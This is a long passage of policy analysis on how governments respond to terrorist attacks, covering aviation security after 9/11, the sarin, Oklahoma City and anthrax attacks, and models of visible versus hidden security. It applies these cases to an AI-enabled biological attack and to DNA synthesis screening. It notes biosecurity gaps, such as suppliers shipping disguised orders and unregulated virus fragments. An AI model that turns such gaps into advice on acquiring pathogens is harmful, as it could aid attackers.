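A large project in 2018 repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. That experiment involved attractive outcomes, so the finding does not directly refute the result about shocks, but it is a reason to trust the paper less.

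In one study that Sunstein describes, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism. In another, people reacted much more strongly to radiation from nuclear waste than to radon, a naturally occurring gas, even when the risk was the same. The outrage that nuclear waste provoked affected their reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

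All these studies measured what people said they would pay or do, not how they voted. They make it plausible that the public would demand action after a frightening attack even if another was unlikely. They don't explain why the public would demand action on AI in particular, since a person terrified of a pandemic has just as much reason to want DNA screening. That depends more on which cause people can picture, so a published chat log would do a lot to direct the demand at AI.

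Some of the public's alarm would also be reasonable. The first mass killing enabled by AI would be evidence that such attacks are possible, so people should raise their estimate of the risk. Sunstein accepts that extensive precautions may have been justified after the anthrax letters of 2001, because nobody knew the probability of further attacks. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticise Sunstein's wider theory, arguing that people's fears often express their cultural values, so treating those fears as errors misses part of what people care about. If they are right, people who already distrust technology companies would be quickest to blame AI, and better statistics would not change many minds.

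Sunstein is pessimistic about calming people with facts. Discussing a small risk tends to make people more worried, even when most of the discussion is reassuring, because it helps them imagine the bad outcome. His best suggestion is to change the subject and let time pass. A minister can hardly do that in the week after an attack, and announcing a new measure is easier than explaining why none is needed.

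### Solutions that wait for a problem

After an attack, governments often adopt a measure that was proposed before it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argues that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. Specialists work on their favourite proposals for years, whether or not politicians are interested. Occasionally a crisis or an election creates a *policy window*, a short period in which advocates can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve.

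A solution can come before the problem it is said to solve. In Kingdon's example, advocates of public transport first promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution when that became the bigger concern, and then as a way to save fuel during the energy crisis of the 1970s. They may have been right each time, but the proposal stayed much the same while the problem changed. This suggests that politicians don't usually start with a problem and then search for its best solution.

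In this account, how ready a proposal is can matter more than how well it fits the problem. A bill that already has a text, sponsors and some support among specialists can pass while the window is open, but a better idea that nobody has drafted probably can't. Congress already has two DNA screening bills before it, so screening has a better chance than its low visibility would suggest. Supporters of the bills would still have to persuade legislators that the attack was a problem of DNA supply as well as of AI.

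### Why rational voters demand too much visible security

Leaders also have to think about blame. Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011) reports on *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, a study of anti-terrorism budgets. It argues that politicians and officials see more risk in voters punishing them for an attack than in the attacks that are probable. A leader with that fear would want measures to point to after an attack.

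It is tempting to conclude that visible measures win because voters are frightened or ignorant. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, shows mathematically that they could win even if every voter were calm and rational. The model has three players:

- The **government** divides a budget between two kinds of counterterrorism and may divert the rest to its own purposes, such as favours for supporters.
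- The **terrorists** choose among several tactics, and switch to another when the government defends against one.
- The **voter** wants security and decides whether to re-elect the government.

One kind of counterterrorism is visible and works against a single tactic, as airport guards do against hijacking. The other kind, such as an informant inside the terrorist group, is hidden and works against every tactic.

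The voter can reward only what they can see. A promise to re-elect any government that spends enough on secret informants would be useless, because the voter can't tell whether the money went to informants or to a minister's friends. The voter therefore uses a rule such as "re-elect the government if it provides at least this much visible security". To be re-elected, the government must then spend on security some of the money it would otherwise divert.

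In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government has $50 million and expects 80 deaths without any protection. Each $10 million spent on intelligence halves the expected deaths, while spending $30 million on guards cuts them by 60 per cent. The ministers want to divert as much of the money as they can, so they fund another $10 million of intelligence only if it would prevent at least 15 deaths.

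| | Guards | Intelligence | Diverted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters demand nothing | $0 | $20m | $30m | 20 |
| Voters demand $30 million of guards | $30m | $10m | $10m | 16 |
| Voters can see and control all spending | $0 | $50m | $0 | 2.5 |

If voters demand nothing, the first $10 million spent on intelligence prevents 40 deaths and the second prevents 20. A third would prevent only 10, so the ministers stop at $20 million. If voters demand guards, the guards reduce expected deaths to 32 before the ministers spend anything on intelligence. The first $10 million then prevents 16 deaths, but a second would prevent only 8, so the ministers stop at $10 million. They accept the demand for guards as long as they value re-election more than the $20 million they can no longer divert.

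The voters are right to demand guards, since doing so reduces expected deaths from 20 to 16. But they end up with far more visible security and many more deaths than they would if they could see everything the government does. The guards also achieve less than they seem to. Expected deaths would have fallen to 8 if the government had kept spending $20 million on intelligence.

That cut in intelligence is an example of a general result in Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which the government's best level of invisible spending falls as visible spending rises. Visible measures remove part of the threat, so each further dollar of invisible spending prevents less harm. They also use up money, which makes the government more reluctant to spend what is left.

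The problem gets worse when terrorists can switch tactics, because guards then have to cover every available tactic. The more tactics there are, the less protection a given sum buys against each, while an informant remains useful against all of them. Bueno de Mesquita finds that the distortion is largest when terrorists have many tactics, or when the government cares much more about diverted money, or less about security, than voters do. Voters can reduce the distortion by making office more attractive to keep, for example by demanding less of the government on matters other than security.

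The model is theoretical and contains no data on real budgets. Its assumption about diverted money may seem too cynical for a country with good auditors, but the same argument works if ministers spend the money on anything they value more than voters do, such as a project in a marginal district.

A second model gives a similar result without hidden spending. In *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability*, a government, a minority community and a voter all want to prevent terrorism and have the same information. When the voter cares more about terrorism, the government does more of what it directly controls, such as policing. The community then cooperates less, and security may fall. Governments also depend on cooperation from AI companies and DNA suppliers. A harsh law passed in a hurry could make a company less willing to volunteer information about a suspicious customer.

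### Where AI rules and DNA screening fit

Bueno de Mesquita's model treats "observable" and "tactic-specific" as the same property. This fits guards, which are both, and informants, which are neither. But a measure can have one property without the other, as the controls considered here do.

| | Works against one tactic or type of weapon | Works against many |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can easily see it | Airport guards, bag searches | Rules on what chatbots may answer |
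| Voters rarely see it | Synthesis screening, precursor controls | Intelligence work, informants |

AI rules are visible and apply across many kinds of weapon, so an attacker can't avoid them by switching weapons, only by switching to a model without safeguards. DNA synthesis screening is less visible and applies only to weapons made with synthetic DNA, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing another kind.

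The model therefore supports only half of the usual complaint about AI rules. It gives a reason to expect governments to adopt too many of them, because voters can see them, but no reason to think they are as easy to avoid as a guard at one airport. It would be hard to persuade voters to support synthesis screening, and attackers could respond to it by switching to other methods, so its advocates can't assume that the less visible control is better.

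Some parts of each control are also more visible than others. Voters notice when a legislature passes an AI law or a chatbot refuses a question, but they can't see *e*, the share of attackers who fail to get help. A government that wants credit therefore has more reason to pass the law than to pay for years of testing.

The same is true of DNA screening. The news would cover the signing of a screening law, but not the inspectors who later place disguised test orders. A government could remedy this by publishing the share of test orders that suppliers caught each year, without naming the suppliers that failed. Voters could then reward good screening much as they now reward guards. In the model's terms, publication would make an unobservable measure observable.

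### Do the public or officials pick the response?

In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government meets a standard set by voters. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an online essay, argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the choice came mostly from political leaders. From 1997, a group of Republicans associated with the think tank Project for the New American Century had argued for removing Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. Several of their allies joined President Bush's administration, but they were one faction among several and could not have started a war.

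Although Iraq had no part in the attacks, they seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile states and their weapons threatened the United States, and the faction gained influence. Vice President Dick Cheney feared that terrorists would next use biological weapons, partly because of war games in which a smallpox attack killed millions. According to the essay, the American public did not call for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

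A reader of the essay points out that 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, which would have made Saudi Arabia a more logical target. But nobody had a plan ready for invading it, because a war there would have wrecked the American economy by raising oil prices. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the attack made a drastic response possible and the response came from existing proposals.

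The essay is weaker evidence on public opinion. Its author disclaims expertise and cites no polls, and the public may have been willing to support an invasion long before anyone campaigned for it. War is also an unusual case because presidents have far more freedom to use force than to regulate domestic industries, whose companies can lobby Congress and challenge rules in court.

Public fear probably determines how much leaders can do and how soon they must act, but leaves the choice of measures to them and their advisers. If so, the response to an AI-enabled attack would depend a great deal on who was in office. An adviser who had worked on DNA screening, for example, could get it included in what the public thought of as an AI law. The essay suggests that a catastrophe caused by misuse of AI could instead give power to people who mainly worry that AI systems will escape human control. The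 AI rules that followed might then limit the development of more capable models but do little about attackers who use existing ones.

### The case for visible measures

Visible measures can also reasonably be defended as a way to reduce fear, as Schneier does with cheap security theatre. Fear is unpleasant, and it makes people do wasteful or dangerous things, such as driving long distances to avoid a safe flight. Sunstein argues that regulation can be justified if the reduction in fear is worth more than the cost, even when the fear is out of proportion to the risk. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he adds that public fear has "ripple effects" that harm more than just the people who are frightened.

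Suppose an AI rule costs $200 million a year and prevents no attacks, but relieves the anxiety of 50 million people. It is worth having if the relief is worth more than $4 a year to each of them. A DNA-screening law might prevent more attacks without reassuring people who are afraid of chatbots. So a government that cares about people's peace of mind has a reason to adopt an AI rule after an AI-enabled attack, even if it knows the rule will not make anyone much safer.

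This argument assumes that the rule would calm people, which it might not do. If talking about a small risk makes people more anxious, months of hearings on an AI law might do the same. If the rule doesn't work, people could also lose any reassurance it gave them after a second attack. And a government could try to reassure people with a measure that works, by explaining that the attackers bought their DNA from a supplier that made no checks and that such sales are now illegal.

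Visible measures may also deter attackers. Airport metal detectors, for example, probably discouraged some people from trying to hijack planes. Secret intelligence work may catch plotters, but it can't deter those who don't know about it.

A visible control deters attackers less when they have good alternatives. A refusal from one chatbot deters little when other models are available, while the threat of arrest is harder to avoid. This strengthens the case for requiring AI companies to report dangerous users, provided the requirement is well publicised. For DNA suppliers, a government could use publicity more selectively, announcing every arrest that followed a suspicious order but keeping secret which suppliers had reported the buyers.

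## Aviation security after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government strengthened cockpit doors and expanded airport screening, which passengers notice far more. Researchers have estimated the costs and benefits of several of the new security measures, so aviation is a good case for asking whether visible security displaces effective security.

### The weakness the hijackers used

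The hijackers' main weapons were knives with blades under four inches long. Their plan worked because cockpits were easy to enter and crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers.

Cockpit doors existed mainly to give pilots privacy, according to *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2002), an emergency rule from the Federal Aviation Administration. Many doors had to vent or swing open if the cabin lost pressure, and they also served as an emergency exit for the pilots. Some airlines gave every crew member a key. *The Four Flights*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, concludes that the hijackers could have used a key, forced the door or lured the pilots out, but nobody knows which they did.

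Crews were following the Common Strategy, a policy from the early 1980s under which they were to land as soon as possible, play for time and not try to overpower hijackers. This was sensible when hijackers wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, because the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But the policy offered no defence against hijackers who intended to die.

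Passengers stopped cooperating with hijackers the same morning. People on the fourth aircraft learned what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers, and the aircraft never reached its target. Passengers and crew also subdued Richard Reid, who tried to set off a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who had one in his underwear in 2009. This change in behaviour cost governments nothing, and Changing Lanes' *Airports Are Too Safe*, an essay against checkpoint screening, describes it as permanent.

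### What governments adopted and how long it lasted

| Measure | What prompted it | When it began | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | 11 September 2001 | Temporary fixes from October 2001, full doors by April 2003 | Still in force |
| Several thousand air marshals, up from 33 | 11 September 2001 | After the attacks | Hiring freeze from 2012 |
| Federal airport screeners | 11 September 2001 | Law of November 2001 | Agency now has over 56,000 staff |
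| Shoe removal | Reid's attempt, December 2001 | Nationwide from 2006 | Ended July 2025 |
| 100 ml limit on liquids | British plot to bomb airliners, 2006 | 2006 | In force in the US, ended at Heathrow in January 2026 |
| Full-body scanners | Abdulmutallab's attempt, 2009 | After the attempt | Still in use |

Regulators and airlines strengthened cockpit doors first. On 9 October 2001, the FAA suspended some safety standards so that airlines could reinforce doors quickly. Major American airlines fitted temporary reinforcements to 4,000 aircraft in 32 days, before any rule required it, according to FreightWaves' *FAA Sets Standards for Cockpit Doors on Cargo Planes*. In January 2002, the FAA ordered the remaining airlines to install internal locks within 45 days and gave all airlines until 9 April 2003 to fit doors that could resist force and small-arms fire. Flight International reported that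 10,000 aircraft worldwide had the new doors by that date, 5,800 of them in the United States.

The cockpit doors cost more than officials expected. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* gives the early estimate of $12,000 to $17,000 per door. Airlines paid between $23,000 and $55,000.

The United States did not make shoe removal a nationwide rule until 2006, nearly five years after the plot that prompted it, according to The Indian Express' *US Airport Security*. The rule lasted about 19 years. The American limit on liquids has lasted longer and was still in force in September 2026, although officials were considering letting some members of PreCheck, a programme for vetted travellers, carry full water bottles (CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026)).

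Heathrow ended its 100 ml limit on liquids in January 2026 after spending £1 billion on better scanners, and it now allows containers of up to two litres. AFAR's *Getting Through Security at London's Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier* reports that rules vary at other airports, and that Manchester, Stansted, Amsterdam and Paris kept the limit. The British government had planned to scrap it nationwide by 2024.

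In both cases, officials relaxed the rule because new machines could do the same check with less trouble, not because they had concluded the check was unnecessary. Changing Lanes calls this a ratchet because an official who keeps a pointless rule faces no penalty, while one who drops it will be blamed for the next attack, whether or not the rule would have prevented it.

Governments do sometimes relax security rules, however. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, list about a dozen airport measures that American officials relaxed without much protest. For example, officials let passengers carry short scissors again in late 2005, and stopped making everyone stay seated for the last half hour of flights into Washington's Reagan airport. Mueller and Stewart also point out that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much as the United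 States on homeland security, and that their politicians do not seem to suffer for it. Officials may therefore overestimate how much voters would punish them for relaxing a rule.

### What a door and an air marshal are worth

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimate how much each measure costs per life saved. They assume that without new security, an attack like that of 11 September would kill 3,000 people once a decade, an average of 300 a year.

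Stewart and Mueller then assume that everything done before boarding, from intelligence work to bag searches, removes half of that risk. They split the other half equally between hardened doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, so each is assigned 16.67 per cent. But marshals can help only on flights they are on. Press estimates put them on about 5 per cent of flights, and Stewart and Mueller allow 10 per cent because marshals may choose riskier flights. On these assumptions, marshals reduce the risk by 1.67 per cent.

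| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Cut in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually try to spend no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Hardened cockpit doors are well within that limit, but air marshals far exceed it.

The figure of 16.67 per cent comes from dividing a half by three, not from observing how many hijackings doors stop. The ranking of doors above marshals is much more reliable. Marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved. A factor of 22.5 comes from their higher overall cost, and a factor of 10 comes from their absence from most flights. Doors would still meet the limit of $10 million per life saved if they cut risk by only 1.33 per cent. Marshals would miss it even if they stopped every hijacking on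 the flights they joined and no other measure worked at all, because each life saved would still cost $30 million.

The cost per life saved also depends on how often attacks are assumed to happen. If a repeat of 11 September would happen only once a century, each life saved would cost $8 million with cockpit doors, which is barely acceptable, and $1.8 billion with air marshals.

In their 2013 study, Stewart and Mueller instead estimate the chance that each layer of security would foil a hijacking. They give hardened doors a 75 per cent chance, flight crews 10 per cent, passengers 5 per cent, and each of 11 layers before boarding 10 per cent. With a small contribution from police officers who happen to be on board, these layers would together foil about 93 per cent of hijackings. Stewart and Mueller then apply the break-even method to three further measures, assuming that a successful attack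 would cost $50 billion.

| Added measure | Yearly cost | Extra hijackings foiled | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barrier, a light gate that blocks the way while the cockpit door is open | $13.5 million | 5 percentage points | One in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | One in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year |

The figure for marshals is generous because Stewart and Mueller round it up to 1 point from their best estimate of 0.6. Without the rounding, marshals would be worth their cost only if they faced about four such attacks a year. A later book by Stewart and Mueller lowers the estimate to 0.2 per cent, according to the Mershon Center's *Mueller, Stewart publish new book on airline security* (2017). The three models differ, but an eightfold range from the same two researchers shows how uncertain these inputs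 are. Marshals are poor value under all of the estimates.

Officials defend such measures as layers that support one another. In 2003 the FAA described the new doors as part of a "system of systems" (Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline*). Each extra layer helps, but leaves fewer attacks for the next one to stop. In the 2013 model, if every aircraft had a secondary barrier and twice as many pilots were armed, cutting the marshals' funding by three-quarters would save $900 million a year and let through only 0.1 per cent more hijackings.

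Layers can also interfere with one another. Stewart and Mueller suggest that passengers who think a marshal is on board might hesitate to fight back. But the government can move marshals at short notice if it learns of a new threat, and the model does not include this benefit.

The estimates leave out the risk that a door designed to keep hijackers out will also protect a murderous pilot. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. By the 2008 estimate of 50 lives saved a year, the doors would make up for that loss in three years, but the estimate assumes a repeat of 11 September every decade.

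### How well screening works

In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security sent testers through airport checkpoints with prohibited items. Screeners missed the items in 67 of 70 tests, or about 96 per cent, as Changing Lanes recounts. According to the essay, no later published test is known.

The failure rate for passenger screening was almost the same as in the MIT test of DNA suppliers, in which 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised orders. Passenger screening is highly visible and few people have ever seen DNA screening, but neither worked well against people who knew how to get around it.

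The testers knew the procedures and were more competent than most terrorists, so the result does not mean that 96 per cent of terrorists would get through. But it does suggest that a 10 per cent chance of detection at the checkpoint, which Stewart and Mueller call "quite conservative", may be too high an estimate.

That hardly changes their conclusion about hijackings. In their model, removing the checkpoint lowers the share of hijackings foiled from 93.4 to 92.6 per cent, while removing the hardened door lowers it to 73.4 per cent. Even if the checkpoint stopped half of all hijackers, as another study they cite estimates, removing it would lower that share by about 4 percentage points, and removing the door would lower it by about 11.

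Cockpit doors do not stop bombs in the cabin, however, and the shoe, liquid and scanner rules were all responses to bombs. The rules should therefore be compared with other ways of stopping bombers, rather than judged redundant because the doors work. Police and intelligence services broke up the 2006 liquids plot, and passengers stopped the bombers who prompted the shoe and scanner rules. Nobody has shown that any of the three rules has prevented an attack since.

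Defenders of screening reply that it works by deterring attacks, which leaves no foiled plots to cite as evidence. Reid and Abdulmutallab may have hidden their bombs in their clothing because checkpoints made simpler methods too risky. If so, screening helped by forcing them to use devices that failed.

### Deterrence and substitution

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from the inspection of every passenger and carry-on bag, which American airports began in January 1973 after 159 hijackings in about a decade. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

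Screening deters some attackers, and some of them switch to other methods. Changing Lanes argues that if screening only moves attacks from planes to trains, its net benefit is zero. That is true only if the new attacks do as much harm as those they replace. A small bomb that might kill a few people on a train could bring down an aircraft and kill everyone on board. But train bombings killed 193 people in Madrid in 2004 and 209 in Mumbai in 2006, each about as many as a large airliner carries. Nobody has established that those attackers chose trains because of airport security.

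Governments responded to the train bombings with more police and cameras, and in some places with bag checks or frisking. None introduced airport-style screening of every passenger. Penn Station in New York handles more than 600,000 people a day, over six times as many as LaGuardia Airport, and searching them all would make the trains nearly useless. Air passengers on long routes have few alternatives, so they put up with screening delays.

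Governments therefore don't always respond to a shocking attack with the most visible rule available. They hold back when the rule would ruin something that people use every day. After an AI-enabled attack, they might reject a rule that made chatbots much worse for everyone. They could still adopt one that ordinary users would barely notice, such as a licence for developers, even if it did nothing to prevent attacks.

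### How the rules spread to other countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common rules for aviation. Its member countries must follow its standards or declare that they do not, but they may ignore its recommendations.

In January 2002 ICAO had no standard that matched the FAA's emergency rule on cockpit doors. The United States instead made hardened doors a condition of access to its market. In June it ordered foreign airlines to fit them on every aircraft that served the country, by the same April 2003 deadline as American airlines (TravelDailyNews' *Airlines meet FAA's hardened cockpit door deadline*). The FAA estimated that the order would affect about 1,920 foreign aircraft. ICAO said its 187 member countries would also install doors that met the American standard (FreightWaves' *FAA Sets Deadline for Foreign Airlines to Meet Deck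 Door Standards*).

The liquid rule spread in a similar way. The United States and Britain restricted liquids after the 2006 plot, and the European Union adopted the 100 ml limit that November. ICAO then recommended the limit to its members, and many more countries adopted it in 2007. Travellers from a country that refused would have had to go through screening again when they changed planes at an airport with the limit.

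The same system therefore spread both an effective measure and a doubtful one. In both cases, a few powerful countries had already written a rule that others could copy, and airlines and passengers needed access to those countries. ICAO did not need evidence that the liquid limit would prevent attacks before recommending it.

A rule that spreads this way is also hard to withdraw, because each country has to change it separately. A traveller can now carry a two-litre bottle of liquid through security at Heathrow but may have to give it up when changing planes in Paris.

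### Why doors came quickly and secondary barriers did not

The stronger cockpit doors fitted after the attacks are evidence against the claim that security theatre crowds out real protection. Congress required the doors and federal screeners in the same law, two months after the attacks. The doors were in place within 19 months, well before the shoe and liquid rules applied nationwide. There is no sign that the air marshals or the screeners delayed them. Airlines paid much of the cost, so the doors did not compete directly with screeners for public money.

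Stronger cockpit doors also had advantages that a more obscure control would lack. Everyone knew that the hijackers had entered the cockpits, so the doors were an obvious answer. The FAA already had the power to require them, and airlines wanted to win back passengers.

Secondary barriers are a better test of what happens to an effective measure that few people have heard of. On many flights, pilots have to open the cockpit door to eat or use the toilet, and Stewart and Mueller cite a study that found a trained team could rush in within seconds. United Airlines fitted barriers to its whole fleet of 500 aircraft in 2004, and the pilots' union called for them across the industry in 2007. In the 2013 study, the barriers were by far the best value of the three measures. Yet the FAA didn't require them until 2023, and then only on newly built aircraft. Investigators never established whether the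 hijackers of 11 September got in through an opened door, so the attacks didn't clearly show a need to close this gap. Meanwhile, the government was spending about 70 times as much on air marshals each year as the barriers would have cost.

After an AI-enabled attack, governments could require DNA screening quickly, as they did stronger cockpit doors, or only after a long delay, as with secondary barriers. In the unscreened-order case, investigators might announce within days that the attackers bought their DNA from a company that checked nothing. Screening would then be as obvious a response as stronger doors were. If investigators never traced the supplier, or took a year to do so, only specialists would argue for screening, and it could be delayed as long as the barriers were.

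Even in the better case, DNA screening would probably take longer to put in place than hardened cockpit doors did. The FAA could ground an aircraft that lacked a hardened door, but no American agency has comparable power over a company that sells DNA to private buyers. Congress would first have to create that power.

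## What governments controlled after biological, chemical and bomb attacks

The FAA could require stronger cockpit doors without affecting anyone outside the airlines. Fertiliser, industrial chemicals and bacteria are harder to control because they have many more legitimate users. Government responses to attacks that used them are a better guide to what governments might do about synthetic DNA.

### Tokyo, March 1995

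On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains at rush hour, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. It was Japan's second sarin incident in less than a year. The authorities had evidence against the cult within hours, according to IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' organisation, and they found large amounts of chemicals and equipment for making sarin on its property.

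Japan enacted a chemical weapons law 16 days after the Tokyo subway attack. It could act that quickly because it already needed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been open for signature since 1993 (Ahmed, 2025, *Marking 30 Years since the Tokyo Subway Attack*). The *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995, Japanese Law Translation) bans chemical weapons, controls who may make certain chemicals, and provides for inspections by an international organisation.

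The Tokyo attack mainly affected when Japan began controlling sarin and similar chemicals. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a short history by Japan's economy ministry (METI), some controls took effect on 5 May 1995, without waiting for the Chemical Weapons Convention, to prevent another such attack. The convention came into force on 29 April 1997, so the attack brought those controls forward by about two years.

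Chemicals were less clearly the bottleneck. The cult had to collect materials and equipment, so a licensing rule might have stopped it or alerted the police. But if detectives had traced the first sarin attack to the cult, they could have prevented the second without any new law.

The law's effect on attacks is unknown. Japan has had no comparable attack since, but the police also arrested the cult's leaders, and such attacks are rare anyway. If they happened in Japan once every 20 years on average, there would be about a one in five chance of none in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack, even if the law had no effect.

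### Oklahoma City and the mail-order plague

A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The main explosive was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. A bomb of that size takes far more fertiliser than a gardener would buy, so a seller could have noticed that the purchase was unusual.

Americans had a second scare that May, when Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris, an Ohio man linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, had some training in microbiology and used a fake letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. Before the vials shipped, he phoned to complain about the delay, and what he said about his planned experiments made the supplier's staff suspicious. The supplier still shipped the vials,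 but its staff told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law had forbidden him to buy plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*).

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed on 24 April 1996, is the law most closely associated with the Oklahoma City bombing, in which a fertiliser bomb killed 168 people. The Act limited prisoners' appeals against death sentences. It also required controls on dangerous pathogens, after an order for plague bacteria that killed nobody. It did not control sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the bomb.

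Congress took the act's pathogen controls from a plan that officials had already written. A White House review had found that the United States restricted dangerous plant and animal pathogens but had no similar rules for those that infect people. A committee from several agencies, which Morse co-chaired, wrote the plan to close this gap and presented it to senators in March 1996. Congress put it into the act seven weeks later. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before they could ship or receive any of 42 listed pathogens and toxins.

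In this case, the government controlled the material first, before anyone had died. The control seems to have worked within its narrow scope. Between 2004 and 2010, after the rules had been tightened, laboratories made 3,412 transfers of listed agents. Only one shipment was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. But there is no comparable figure for the years before the rule, and the Harris case shows that an alert supplier could sometimes stop a suspicious customer without the rule.

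### The fertiliser rule that never took effect

Congress first ordered controls on ammonium nitrate sales in a spending act for 2008, more than 12 years after the bombing. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule in August 2011. According to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page from CISA, the department's infrastructure security agency, buyers and sellers would have to register, and the agency would check each of them against the government's terrorist watchlist. Sellers would have to turn away anyone without a registration number and photo identification, report thefts, and keep records for two years.

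The rule has still not taken effect, so 31 years after the bombing the federal government has no registration system for people who buy ammonium nitrate. Officials collected comments until December 2011 and published a technical assessment in 2019, according to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* listed the rule under "Long-Term Actions", a heading for rules that an agency does not expect to act on within a year. CISA still describes the programme as "proposed".

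The delay may have reduced safety less than it seems. A watchlist check stops only people whom the government already suspects, and a bomb maker can switch to other ingredients. The identification and record-keeping requirements would probably have helped more than the watchlist check, by deterring some buyers and making others easier to trace.

The United States has also lost its main programme for securing chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Congress ordered the programme in a spending bill, and it began in 2007. It identified about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk and made them meet 18 security standards, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's auditors. C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground*, a 2014 article in a chemistry magazine, reports that in 2012 officials still had not approved a single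 site's security plan.

The US chemical plant security program's legal authority expired in July 2023. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the lapse largely to one senator's objection to renewing it. Operators of high-risk plants now decide how much security their plants need.

The lapse also ended watchlist checks on about 500,000 workers and visitors, which had cost CISA about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that CISA offer the checks again to plants that volunteer, but CISA did not agree. CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security. Its active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. The budget request for 2026 gave the delay to the fertiliser rule as one reason for cutting chemical inspectors (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

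### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials announced the first case on 4 October, when the country already feared another attack like that of 11 September.

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 22 days later. Among many other things, the act made it a crime to possess a dangerous pathogen without a peaceful purpose. It also banned possession of listed pathogens by certain people, including convicted felons, fugitives, and most citizens of countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism.

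When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, the CDC could list only those that had shipped or received it since April 1997. A second law, in June 2002, therefore made laboratories register the pathogens they held as well as those they transferred. It also let officials inspect laboratories and required security checks on everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and about 13,000 people were approved for access.

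Congress passed both laws before anyone knew who had sent the letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) says that investigators did not know for years whether the culprit was a foreign state, a terrorist group or an individual. In 2007 they traced the spores to a flask at an Army laboratory, and they concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept it, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

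No court has tested that conclusion. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises a review the FBI requested. The reviewers found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from the flask but did not rule out other sources. They took no position on Ivins's guilt.

If the Department of Justice is right that a trusted Army researcher sent the anthrax letters, the control that mattered most was the supervision of scientists who already had permission to work with anthrax. Barring felons and fugitives does little to stop such a person. In July 2010, nearly nine years after the letters, a presidential order led to stricter rules for the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that hold them must now keep assessing whether staff are suitable and train people to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

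The effect of these rules on security is hard to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but they may have had none before either. Morse also accepts the critics' point that someone with microbiology training could collect many of the listed pathogens from nature. The rules also cover some synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that for viruses they cover only whole genomes, so a customer can buy fragments without registering.

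The evidence on how the rules affected research is better. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted the papers published per million dollars of American funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The first two columns of figures come from CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and the third is calculated from them.

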